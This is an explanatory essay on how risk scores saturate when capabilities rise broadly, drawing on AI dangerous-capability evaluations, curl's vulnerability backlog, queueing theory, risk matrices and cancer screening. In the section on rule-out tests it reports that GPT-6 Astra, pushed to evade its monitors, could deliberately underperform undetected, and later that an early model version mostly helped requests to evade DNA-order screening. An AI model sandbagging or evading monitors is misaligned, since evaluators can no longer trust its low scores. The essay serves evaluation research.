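# Risk Scores That Saturate When Capabilities Rise Across the Board

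## What a risk score is for, and how it can saturate

A risk score is a number or level that indicates how dangerous something is. Software maintainers score security flaws, and AI companies score their own models before release, to find the few that need attention or restraint. If all the items being scored become more capable at about the same time, most of them can end up with the same high score. The score has then saturated, meaning that people can no longer use it to tell those items apart.

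In September 2026, OpenAI rated two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, High for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, one level below its maximum, Critical. These identical ratings don't show how much the models' test results differed. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Sol scored 81.7% on it and Luna 43.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that covers the whole GPT-6 family.

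The ratings could still be correct, because OpenAI reserves High for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, and two models can exceed that threshold by very different margins. The pattern had also appeared earlier, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which gives the same pair of High ratings to a flagship, a cheaper model and the cheapest one. By November, both of OpenAI's newest models had reached Critical, the top cybersecurity rating, according to an OpenAI finding quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

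### Thresholds, gates and queues

A threshold is the score at which a stated action is required. For instance, OpenAI tests its models on 322 virology troubleshooting questions and uses a threshold of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A score above the threshold is one piece of evidence for a High rating, which brings stricter safeguards. Triage means deciding which items get limited attention first. People often use one score for both thresholds and triage, which does little harm until the scores bunch up.

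The two purposes correspond to two kinds of decision. A gate decision settles whether an item may proceed. Around the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, AI companies promised to define risk thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below those thresholds (*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text). To keep that promise, a company has to know how dangerous its model is in absolute terms, not just whether a competitor's model is worse.

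Deciding which item in a queue comes first only requires ranking the items. In the autumn of 2026, the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations, had twenty-two security flaws waiting for a fix. One was a good deal more serious than the rest, so they brought the next release forward by a few weeks, as project lead Daniel Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Moving a release date does take some judgement of how bad a flaw is in itself, but the team only had to compare the twenty-two flaws to see which should set the date.

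A score's discrimination is how well it ranks more dangerous items above less dangerous ones. Its calibration is how well its stated level of risk matches the harm that actually occurs. A queue needs only discrimination, because adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the order. The same increase would make a gate stop items it should let through, so a gate also needs calibration.

### Test saturation, label saturation and overload

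People say "saturated" of several different troubles, and it pays to keep them apart because they have different remedies.

Test saturation means that scores bunch near a test's maximum, so the test can't distinguish between strong performers. Label saturation means that nearly every item receives the same risk level. Sol and Luna were both rated High although their ExploitBench scores differed by almost forty points, which is label saturation without test saturation. The reverse happened in the same family of models. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to assess High cybersecurity capability, an internal set of hacking puzzles and a public benchmark called CVE-Bench, because its models had saturated them. Its labels still separated the models, with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the family, rated Critical while Sol and Luna stayed at High. OpenAI could make this distinction because it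 had harder tests to replace the old ones.

Overload occurs when people flag more items than those who must deal with the flags can handle, and it can happen even when scores are not bunched together. Curl is again the clearest example. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the rate of incoming security reports at about double that of 2025, which had itself been more than double that of earlier years. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, by late May the team was getting more than one report a day and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever before. Yet a few months later the maintainers could still rank one flaw as worse than twenty-one others. Saturation can also occur without overload, as when three models have identical ratings but a large company can still examine them one by one.

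Saturation differs from a false alarm, which is a flag on an item that is not dangerous. Until early 2026, false alarms were curl's main problem. People sent in so many worthless AI-written reports that on February 1 the project ended its bug bounty, which paid for valid findings. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says the worthless reports stopped in about March and describes the new state as "high quality chaos". In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg says the project now gets "really good security reports", almost all of them prepared with AI. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js back up that account from their own projects.

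The curl team confirms around 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, so somebody still has to read the roughly five in six that come to nothing. But that share is at or above its 2024 level, before the surge in AI-generated reports, and the volume has multiplied since, so the number of real flaws reported must have multiplied too. At one report a day, 15% comes to about one confirmed vulnerability a week. A better junk filter wouldn't reduce the work of handling those, so the team needs more people or a way to prioritize.

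Suppose a government office receives ten new AI models, all correctly rated High risk. The office still can't tell from the ratings which model to examine first.

### A real rise in danger, or a test that has become too easy

When scores cluster at the maximum, the models may have become more dangerous, or the test may have become too easy for reasons that have little to do with danger. For example, the test's answers may have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination. Both explanations probably apply to Astra and ExploitBench.

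Astra scored 100% on the test, even with its reasoning set to the minimum. OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated. In one task, for example, Astra was given the description of a 2023 flaw and its fix but failed to build an attack from them, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra succeeded in 31.5% of cases.

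The perfect score was therefore a poor guide to what Astra could do with a flaw it had not seen before. The rise in capability was still real, since on the same fresh set Sol reached at most 5.5% and Luna solved nothing. OpenAI's experts also had Astra work, under supervision but without hints, on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel in a laboratory. It found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them. When a test saturates, it is worth testing models on new problems of the same kind and on something closer to the real task.

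A test can also saturate without contamination. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a simulated company network as its hardest test of hacking skill. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every run there. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, completed all twelve, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra had completed eleven when a technical fault stopped the twelfth. The results clearly show that both newer models are far better at this task than GPT-5.6 Sol. They give almost no information about which of the two Astras is better, and the test will be just as little help in judging whether the next model improves on them.

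### How developers test for danger and what they promise

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the ideal test for biological weapons, in which capable novices with a laboratory and an AI model are asked to produce and release a weapon, then compared with a group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use stand-ins, such as laboratory work on a harmless organism or, far more often, sets of questions. How much each stand-in proves is uncertain. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.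 It also cites a trial in which 153 participants had to do the laboratory work itself, and mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many completed the multi-step task. The first result would justify a high risk score and the second would not, though both concern roughly the same danger.

Most of the question sets are rule-out tests, which support a claim of safety only when the model fails them. The test is easier than the harmful task, so a model that fails it presumably can't do the task either. A pass removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model can do the harmful task. Evaluators who use these tests try to err on the side of overestimating danger. On one set of 60 questions about hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats, Astra answered 63% correctly, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals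 as correct because the model might have known the answers. That raised the score to 90%, so the test could no longer support a claim of safety.

A model that fails a test may still have the capability being tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one. Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a public benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated tries. It helps if a developer tries hard to get the best performance out of a model before trusting a low score, but the developer can't know when it has tried hard enough.

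When models pass the rule-out tests, the result is what Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are too easy to show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies end. OpenAI was in a similar position when it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" under its own policy. This statement was about what the evidence could exclude, and it was enough to trigger precautions.

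These policies are frontier safety frameworks, published documents in which a developer ties capability thresholds to required safeguards ("frontier" means the most capable current models). Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They are built from if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays deployment, or even development, until they are.

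The Carnegie Endowment's worked example concerns a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model has this capability, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do this should not even keep the model. Because the tests are imperfect, a framework can also build in a buffer by requiring the safeguards when a model comes near the capability.

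Conditional commitments are politically attractive because people who expect the danger soon and people who never expect it can both agree to them. The second group expects to have to do little beyond the testing. These commitments have also had practical effects. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it chose to treat the product as High in biology, "activating the associated safeguards" (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). Anthropic had activated its own stricter safeguards two months earlier. Anthropic has since loosened its scheme. The February 2026 version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, partly because one company may be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels.

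A label in such a framework exists to trigger safeguards. Five models can share a label and it still serves that purpose, as long as all five need the same protection, but the shared label can't be used to rank them.

### Why capabilities rise together

Labels bunch more because models mostly improve in several fields at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the model state-of-the-art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. This is probably because a general-purpose model gets its skills from shared sources. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) lists advances in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from trial and reward. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a common cause like this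 could produce a dangerous capability and its expected warning signs together, and that better ways of drawing out a model's abilities could increase both at once.

Competing developers can use similar methods, so capabilities can rise across companies as well as across skills. An even rise leaves the ranking of items unchanged, but an uneven one can reorder them. Recent gains look uneven, at least between fields. CSIS expects hacking ability to grow faster than the ability to cause biological or nuclear harm, because hacking happens entirely on computers and because training favours skills, like coding, whose results are easy to check. OpenAI's own results are consistent with this. Astra broke into ten of 22 software targets, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. On a test of predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored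 0.529.

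## What happens to a threshold when the whole population rises

Suppose 1,000 items have normally distributed risk scores. A threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average flags the top 5%, or 50 items. The reviewers have time for 50 items, so they examine all the flagged ones.

Suppose every item becomes more dangerous by the same amount and the threshold stays fixed. After a rise of two standard deviations, the threshold is below the new average and flags about 639 items. After a rise of four, it flags about 991. The 50 most dangerous items are the same as before because an even rise doesn't change the order, though real rises may be less even. But reviewers who see only the flag can't tell which 50 they are. If they pick 50 flagged items at random, their chance of picking any given one of the most dangerous is 50 divided by the number flagged.

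| Rise (standard deviations) | Items flagged | Chance of reviewing one of the 50 most dangerous | Entropy of the flag (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 0.29 |
| 1 | about 260 | 19% | 0.83 |
| 2 | about 639 | 8% | 0.94 |
| 3 | about 912 | 5.5% | 0.43 |
| 4 | about 991 | 5% | 0.08 |

Reviewers who picked 50 of the 1,000 at random would also have a 5% chance, so the flag does not help them after a rise of four standard deviations and helps very little after a rise of two. Most of the loss comes early, since a rise of only 0.36 standard deviations doubles the number of flags to 100 and halves the chance.

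All 639 items exceed the level of danger that used to justify a review, so none of the additional flags is a false alarm. Even if reviewers found the right 50, they would leave the other 589 unexamined.

### Why triage fails before the flag does

The last column of the table measures how much the flag tells anyone. If a share p of items has the flag, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

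The flag's entropy is the average amount, in bits, that a person learns from being told whether an item is flagged. It is zero when every item is flagged or none is, since the answer is then known in advance, and it peaks at one bit when exactly half are flagged. Because the score alone determines the flag, the entropy is also the amount of information the flag carries about the score.

By this measure, the flag improves until the population has risen by 1.645 standard deviations, where entropy reaches its maximum, and then gets worse. At that maximum, the threshold flags 500 items, and the reviewers find five of the 50 most dangerous, all of which they used to find. At a rise of two standard deviations, the flag still carries more than three times as much information as it did at the start, but the reviewers find only about four of the 50.

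The flag fails for triage because it no longer divides the items at the point where reviewers have to stop. Originally it separated the 50th item from the 51st, which was exactly that point. After a rise of two standard deviations, it separates the 639th from the 640th and doesn't help reviewers choose among the 639 flagged items. It still identifies the 361 items below the threshold, which is useful for a gate decision about what may proceed without review. After a rise of four standard deviations, only nine items lack the flag, and it hardly helps with either decision.

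In this example, then, the reviewers are overloaded well before the labels saturate. Hiring could fix the overload, but it would take almost thirteen times the staff. Sorting the 639 flagged items by score and reviewing the top 50 is much cheaper. It also restores the 100% chance, provided that somebody kept the scores and that they haven't bunched up as well.

### When items keep arriving

The 1,000 items above came as a single batch, but most reviewers face a stream. Suppose 1,000 new items appear each week and a team completes on average 50 reviews in a 40-hour week, one at a time. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random moments and the length of a review varies randomly too (both intervals follow an exponential distribution). The average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is then

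1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

With 40 flagged items a week, this is a tenth of a week, or four working hours. With 45 it is eight hours, and with 49 it is a full week. The time grows so steeply because the team can't save its idle hours for later, and the less slack it has, the longer it takes to recover from a busy spell.

At 50 arrivals a week, the formula divides by zero and the backlog never settles around an average. Above 50, the backlog grows each week by the difference between arrivals and reviews. After the rise of two standard deviations, 639 flagged items arrive each week and only 50 are reviewed, so the backlog grows by 589 a week and passes 30,000 within a year.

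So the original threshold was already too low for a stream, though it was right for a single batch. A careful team would have set it to flag perhaps 40 items a week. Even then, a rise of just under a tenth of a standard deviation would increase that to 49 and make the average time ten times as long. Someone watching the scores might not notice such a small rise.

A team can protect its most urgent items by reviewing them first. Suppose 45 flagged items arrive each week and five are urgent. By the formulas in Virtamo's lecture notes, *Priority queues*, an urgent item waits an average of 48 minutes for its review to begin, and any other item waits eight hours. If the team ignored urgency, every item would wait a little over seven hours on average. Reviewing urgent items first therefore shortens the wait by about six and a half hours for each of the five urgent items and lengthens it by about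 48 minutes for each of the other forty. The total wait stays the same, which is an instance of Kleinrock's conservation law. As long as all kinds of item take equally long to review on average, changing the order can shift waiting from some items to others but can't reduce the total.

Now suppose that all 45 items receive the urgent label. The label no longer distinguishes between them, so the team takes them in order of arrival. The five that used to wait 48 minutes now wait over seven hours, even though the number of arrivals hasn't changed. Label saturation has turned a priority queue into first come, first served, and an item's arrival date usually has nothing to do with how dangerous it is.

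Priorities matter even more in an overload. Virtamo points out that when the total load exceeds capacity, only the queues below a certain priority grow without bound. In a week with 639 arrivals, the five urgent items would still wait less than an hour if the label stayed on them alone, and the backlog would build up entirely among the rest. If the label spread to all 639, the five would wait in the backlog with everything else.

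### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Many organisations assign their labels using a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) argues that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is range compression, which means that a matrix gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes and so provides no basis for ranking them.

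*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which compares two fuel leaks. The first spills one ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The one-ounce spill counts as negligible in severity, so its overall rating is medium, while the ten-pound spill counts as marginal or even critical, so its overall rating is high. But the one-ounce spills add up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, so the matrix gives the higher rating to the leak that loses less fuel.

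The error occurs because the top category of the frequency scale has no upper limit, so the scale cannot show that one leak happens 840 times as often as the other. A general rise causes the same error across a whole population by pushing more and more items into the top category. Krisper writes that the highest risks "get all clumped up together in the highest class", where they may be orders of magnitude apart.

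Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. In an example following Cox's construction, frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, and both scales are split into low and high at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 has a risk (the product of the two numbers) of 0.09, but the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has a greater risk, 0.14, but gets a low rating because it is low on both scales. Every medium hazard in this example is less risky than every low one, so choosing between them at random would work better than following the matrix.

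Cox also proved a theorem about what a risk matrix can be relied on to do, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains step by step. The minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that every risk in the top category exceeds every risk in the bottom one. Meeting it takes at least three categories. Cox also requires that a small increase in a risk never move it straight from the bottom category to the top, and that equal risks share a category as far as a grid allows. Only one three-by-three matrix satisfies all three requirements. Its single top-category cell is the one where both likelihood and severity are high, and five of its nine cells are in the bottom category.

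A well-built matrix can therefore do little more than separate the worst risks from the mildest. After a large enough rise, no items are left in the bottom category, so the guarantee no longer applies to any pair.

The figure of 10% is less damning than it sounds. In the example of 1,000 items, the original flag could order only the 9.5% of pairs with one flagged and one unflagged item, yet it gave the reviewers exactly the 50 items they needed. After the rise of two standard deviations, it could order 46% of pairs but was nearly useless for triage. As with entropy, the number of distinctions a score makes matters less than whether it separates the items reviewers can get to from the rest.

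Hospital emergency departments also have this trouble with ties. Many sort patients using the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports that more than half of all visits in the United States end up at level 3. A review, *Artificial intelligence assisted acute patient journey*, describes how Levin and colleagues tried to split this middle group with a machine-learning model. In their data, level 3 held 65% of 172,726 visits, so two patients picked at random would both be at level 3 about 42% of the time. The patients whom the model moved up to level 1 or 2 were almost five times as likely to have a critical outcome, a difference that staff could have acted on but that the shared level had concealed.

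A fixed level can also carry a different risk when the people in it are sicker. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, studied 418,025 emergency stays at one American hospital, counting death in hospital or admission to intensive care within 24 hours as a critical outcome. Patients aged 80 and over had 1.96 times the risk of patients aged 18 to 64 at the same level. The index also ranked the older patients less accurately. Its C statistic, the chance that it ranks a patient who has a critical outcome ahead of one who doesn't (with ties counting as half), was 0.754 for them and 0.818 for the younger group. Calibration and discrimination were therefore both worse among the oldest patients, although the index was the same.

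### The case for coarse categories

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept Cox's mathematics but dispute how much it matters in practice. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that a matrix, used well, makes priorities more consistent, directs decision-makers to the highest risks and prompts discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a paper on electric vertical take-off aircraft, acknowledges the weaknesses of traditional matrices but builds an adapted one, partly because people understand the colour coding at once.

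The best evidence for the defence comes from Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), who tested Cox's warning in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* They placed twelve infections that a blood transfusion can transmit in a matrix, using Canadian estimates of how common each one was. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the kind of negative correlation under which Cox expected trouble. The matrix did show range compression, with risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold spread, in the low category. But it still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. The researchers produced a reversal only after adding data points generated from a curve they had fitted to the real ones.

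They conclude that organisations should keep the matrix and use it to inform decisions, but not to determine them. That seems fair for the data they had, though twelve infections are a small test, and decades of work on blood safety had already removed the worst risks. No real hazard was rated high or very high, so their matrix was crowded at the bottom, where ties do little damage because nobody would act on those risks first. After a general rise in capabilities, the crowding is at the top, where ties matter more because those are the risks people act on.

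One repair, from Levine, is to use logarithmic scales, so that each category covers, for example, a tenfold range. Risks would then have to rise much further to fill an organisation's top category, but they would still fill it eventually if it had no upper limit. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* is more sceptical and advises against coarse rankings where risks differ by orders of magnitude.

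Some of the benefits that Talbot lists remain when scores saturate. A team can have a good discussion about risks that are all rated high, and its members may rate them very consistently. But the ratings no longer help them find the highest priorities, because that depends on the top category being small. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which proposed that AI developers use risk matrices to prioritise among catastrophic risks, describes a rule with the same limitation. An organisation can decide that it must always treat risks with both the highest likelihood and the highest consequence. This works well for three such risks, but with three hundred the organisation has to treat them all at once.

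### Raising the threshold

The obvious response to too many flags is to raise the threshold until the number of flags fits the capacity. In the example, raising it by two standard deviations brings the number back to 50 and flags the right ones.

Bowel cancer screening is a real example of this. Programmes measure traces of blood in a stool sample and refer people above a cut-off for a colonoscopy, which is expensive and needs specialists. Aznar-Gimeno, Carrera-Lasfuentes and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-Based Selection on the Appropriate FIT Cut-Off Point in CRC Screening Programs*, used records from the Spanish region of Aragón to estimate what would happen if the pandemic left too few colonoscopies. At the usual cut-off of 20 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram, every 100,000 invitations led to 6,606 colonoscopies. If only 60% of these were available, choosing at random among the people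 above the cut-off would miss 135 cancers a year per 100,000 people invited. Raising the cut-off to 51 would miss 36, and keeping the old cut-off but calling men first, since they are at higher risk, would miss 87.

Raising the cut-off works better than a lottery because the amount of blood gives information that the yes-or-no result leaves out. The 36 missed cancers show that a real score ranks people imperfectly, whereas the example of 1,000 items assumed that the score was right about all of them.

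In 2014, more people than expected took part in the Netherlands' new colorectal cancer screening programme, and more of them tested positive. Referrals exceeded colonoscopy capacity, so the programme raised its cut-off from 15 to 47 halfway through the year. *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program* (Kooyker, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues, 2020) compared people first tested before the change with people first tested after it. Everyone's second test, two years later, used the higher cut-off.

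In the first round, screening found cancers or advanced growths in 43.3 of every 1,000 participants at the low cut-off and 31.5 at the high one. The gap narrowed after the second round, which brought the totals to 52.6 and 45.6. For cancers alone, the totals over both rounds were 7.5 and 6.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors performed 12.7 colonoscopies for each cancer they found at the high cut-off, compared with 14.9 at the low one.

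The harm from the change fell on people whose first result was at least 15 but below 47, who would have had a colonoscopy under the old rule and didn't get one. In the second round, screening found cancer or an advanced growth in about 12% of them. The programme could catch many of the cases it had missed only because these growths usually develop slowly and it tested people again. With an AI model, nobody gets a similar chance to correct a miss once the weights are public.

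A higher threshold also makes old and new labels hard to compare. The European Union's energy labels for appliances ran from A to G until so many products scored well that regulators added A+, A++ and A+++, and eventually returned to a scale from A to G. An A on the new scale doesn't mean the same as an A on the old one. Krisper observes that labels stating power consumption in watts would never have needed the change.

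For appliances this is mostly an inconvenience, but with a risk score it can hide the rise. If the reviewers raise their threshold whenever the flags exceed 50, they will always have 50 flags, however much more dangerous the population has become. In the example, the higher threshold also removes the flag from 589 items that are as dangerous as they were the day before, so those items now proceed without a review. That is acceptable if the old threshold was only a way of dividing the reviewers' time, but not if it marked the point at which an item was too dangerous to proceed unreviewed.

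## Dangerous-capability tests that leading models now pass

Developers often use a pass mark on a test to decide when an AI model is too dangerous to proceed without review. When every new model passes, they can't raise the mark the way a screening programme raises its cut-off to match the number of cases people have time to review, because the mark is set at the level of capability considered dangerous. Developers have mostly replaced the tests instead, but the replacements also have weaknesses.

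### The reasoning behind a rule-out test

When a model fails a rule-out test, the claim that it is safe depends on five steps, which OpenAI's biology tests illustrate well.

A dangerous-capability test starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and how. In OpenAI's, a novice uses a model to create a known biological threat. The next step is to name a skill that the novice would need the model to supply. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory work is one of the main bottlenecks, especially the hands-on knowledge that people rarely write down and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Then somebody writes a test of that skill, usually a set of questions, and sets a pass mark, which OpenAI often puts at the 80th percentile of expert scores. The last step is to infer that a model that falls short can't enable the harm, which follows if a model needs the skill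 to enable the harm and any model with the skill would reach the pass mark.

Passing one of these tests doesn't show that a model can cause the harm, even though failing suggests that it can't. A model that passes has shown one necessary skill, and the harm may require a dozen others, just as a lorry licence requires more than passing the written part of a driving test.

A hypothetical example shows how a general rise in capability makes a pass worthless as evidence. Suppose reviewers put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10%, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time and a harmless one 20%. A failure then lowers the chance of danger to 0.7%, and a pass raises it to 35%. Now suppose models improve until 95% of the harmless ones pass too, because they answer biology questions very well but still couldn't guide a novice through the laboratory work. A pass now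 leaves the chance of danger at 10%.

The easier a test is compared with causing the real harm, the more reassuring it is when a model fails. But models also pass easier tests sooner, so developers inevitably lose the most reassuring tests first.

A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the testers drew out its best performance, and a model could also hold back on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors in experiments, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. The experiments don't show that Astra does this unprompted, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But because a model can do this, evaluators now need separate evidence before they trust a low score.

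### Biology

When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, it already described biology testing as "reaching saturation." In September 2026, it reported the following results for GPT-6 Astra on four tests of laboratory know-how.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
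| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI compares the last column with the pass mark, so Astra passed three tests and failed one. Under the strict logic of a rule-out test, that one failure would be enough to clear Astra if spotting errors in published protocols is a necessary skill. OpenAI treated Astra as High anyway, as a precaution. That was probably right, because 108 questions are an unreliable measure of a necessary skill and OpenAI based its pass mark on only 19 scientists. But it means that OpenAI more or less weighs the four results together instead of letting one failure rule out the risk.

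OpenAI thinks the test of hands-on knowledge could be saturated and the one on unpublished protocols may be close to it, and it is considering retiring both. Although 63.5% is far from full marks, a rule-out test can stop being useful well before scores bunch near the maximum, because it can't rule anything out once every serious model clears the pass mark.

Models have outscored expert virologists on the virology test for some time. The experts average about 22%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored 40%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all of the company's models, notes that every model listed beats the human baseline and gives the scores only to show the trend. The same table shows that Opus 4.6 passed other tests. It beat the human baseline on all four tasks from a public set on laboratory biology.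 On two longer virology tasks with a threshold of 0.8, the highest scores among Anthropic's models were 0.89 and 0.91.

SecureBio, a non-profit that supplied the virology questions, also tests models before release. GPT-5.6 Sol set records on three of the four knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in biological capability. It is hard to tell from such results whether the capability has levelled off or the questions have stopped detecting improvements.

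Tests of safeguards can still produce a clear result, and lead to a fix, when tests of knowledge no longer do. SecureBio's most useful finding came from a test of whether models would help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every one.

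### Cybersecurity

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had saturated the company's cybersecurity tests by February 2026. OpenAI's tests also saturated within months. OpenAI reports that on ExploitBench, a test of browser attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% in the summer and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September.

Contamination may account for part of that perfect score, and the scoring rule probably helped too. The test consists of 41 known flaws, and a model gets five attempts at each. It receives full credit for a flaw if any attempt ends with the model running code of its own choosing, so it could score 100% while failing four of its five attempts at each flaw. ExploitGym, a test with 869 challenges, gives no credit for partial progress and requires the model to use the intended flaw. Astra solved 42.4% of it and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, so scores still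 have plenty of room to rise.

A new test doesn't guarantee room for scores to rise. OpenAI introduced SRE-Bench with Astra. In this test, a model must work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. The test's designers used privately developed programs so that none could have appeared in a model's training data. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of the challenges within four attempts, and Astra solved 99.2%. The test was nearly saturated the first time OpenAI reported it, and leaked answers are an unlikely explanation.

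Testers outside the companies have had a similar experience. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute. By December, both Astra models had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network. Nobody had planted a way in, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. But no defenders were at work on the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result is worse than most people would have guessed a year earlier, but it shows what the models could do against a hardened network that nobody was watching, and doesn't show that they could beat a defended company.

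The firm Irregular has a test that still separates strong models. It has 226 challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Passing a cybersecurity test is stronger evidence of a dangerous capability than passing a biology test. Biology questions stand in for laboratory work that nobody can safely test in full. Cybersecurity tests can come much closer to the harmful task, because a working attack on real software is much the same in a test as outside it. OpenAI could state that Astra had crossed its highest cybersecurity threshold because its experts had watched the model break into a widely used browser. In biology, it could only say that it was treating the model as dangerous as a precaution.

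### Automated AI research

Developers also test whether a model could do the work of AI researchers. Such a model might speed up AI progress, and with it every other risk in this section. In February 2026, Anthropic wanted to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the next level of autonomy, as quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*. Opus 4.6 had saturated, or nearly saturated, most tasks in one internal suite, where a model improves machine-learning code and trains smaller models. On a second suite, built from scaled-down research projects, it scored 0.613 against a pass mark of 0.6, which the suite's designer had chosen by judgement. SmarterX reports that Opus 4.6 also achieved a 427-fold speed-up in optimising low-level code,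 against a threshold of 300 meant to represent 40 hours of human work. The one clear exception in the Risk Report was a set of 45 hard software problems, which test engineering more than research. The model solved about 21 of them on average.

Anthropic had said that month that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, it had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. This was sensible because the extra scrutiny no longer depended on a test result.

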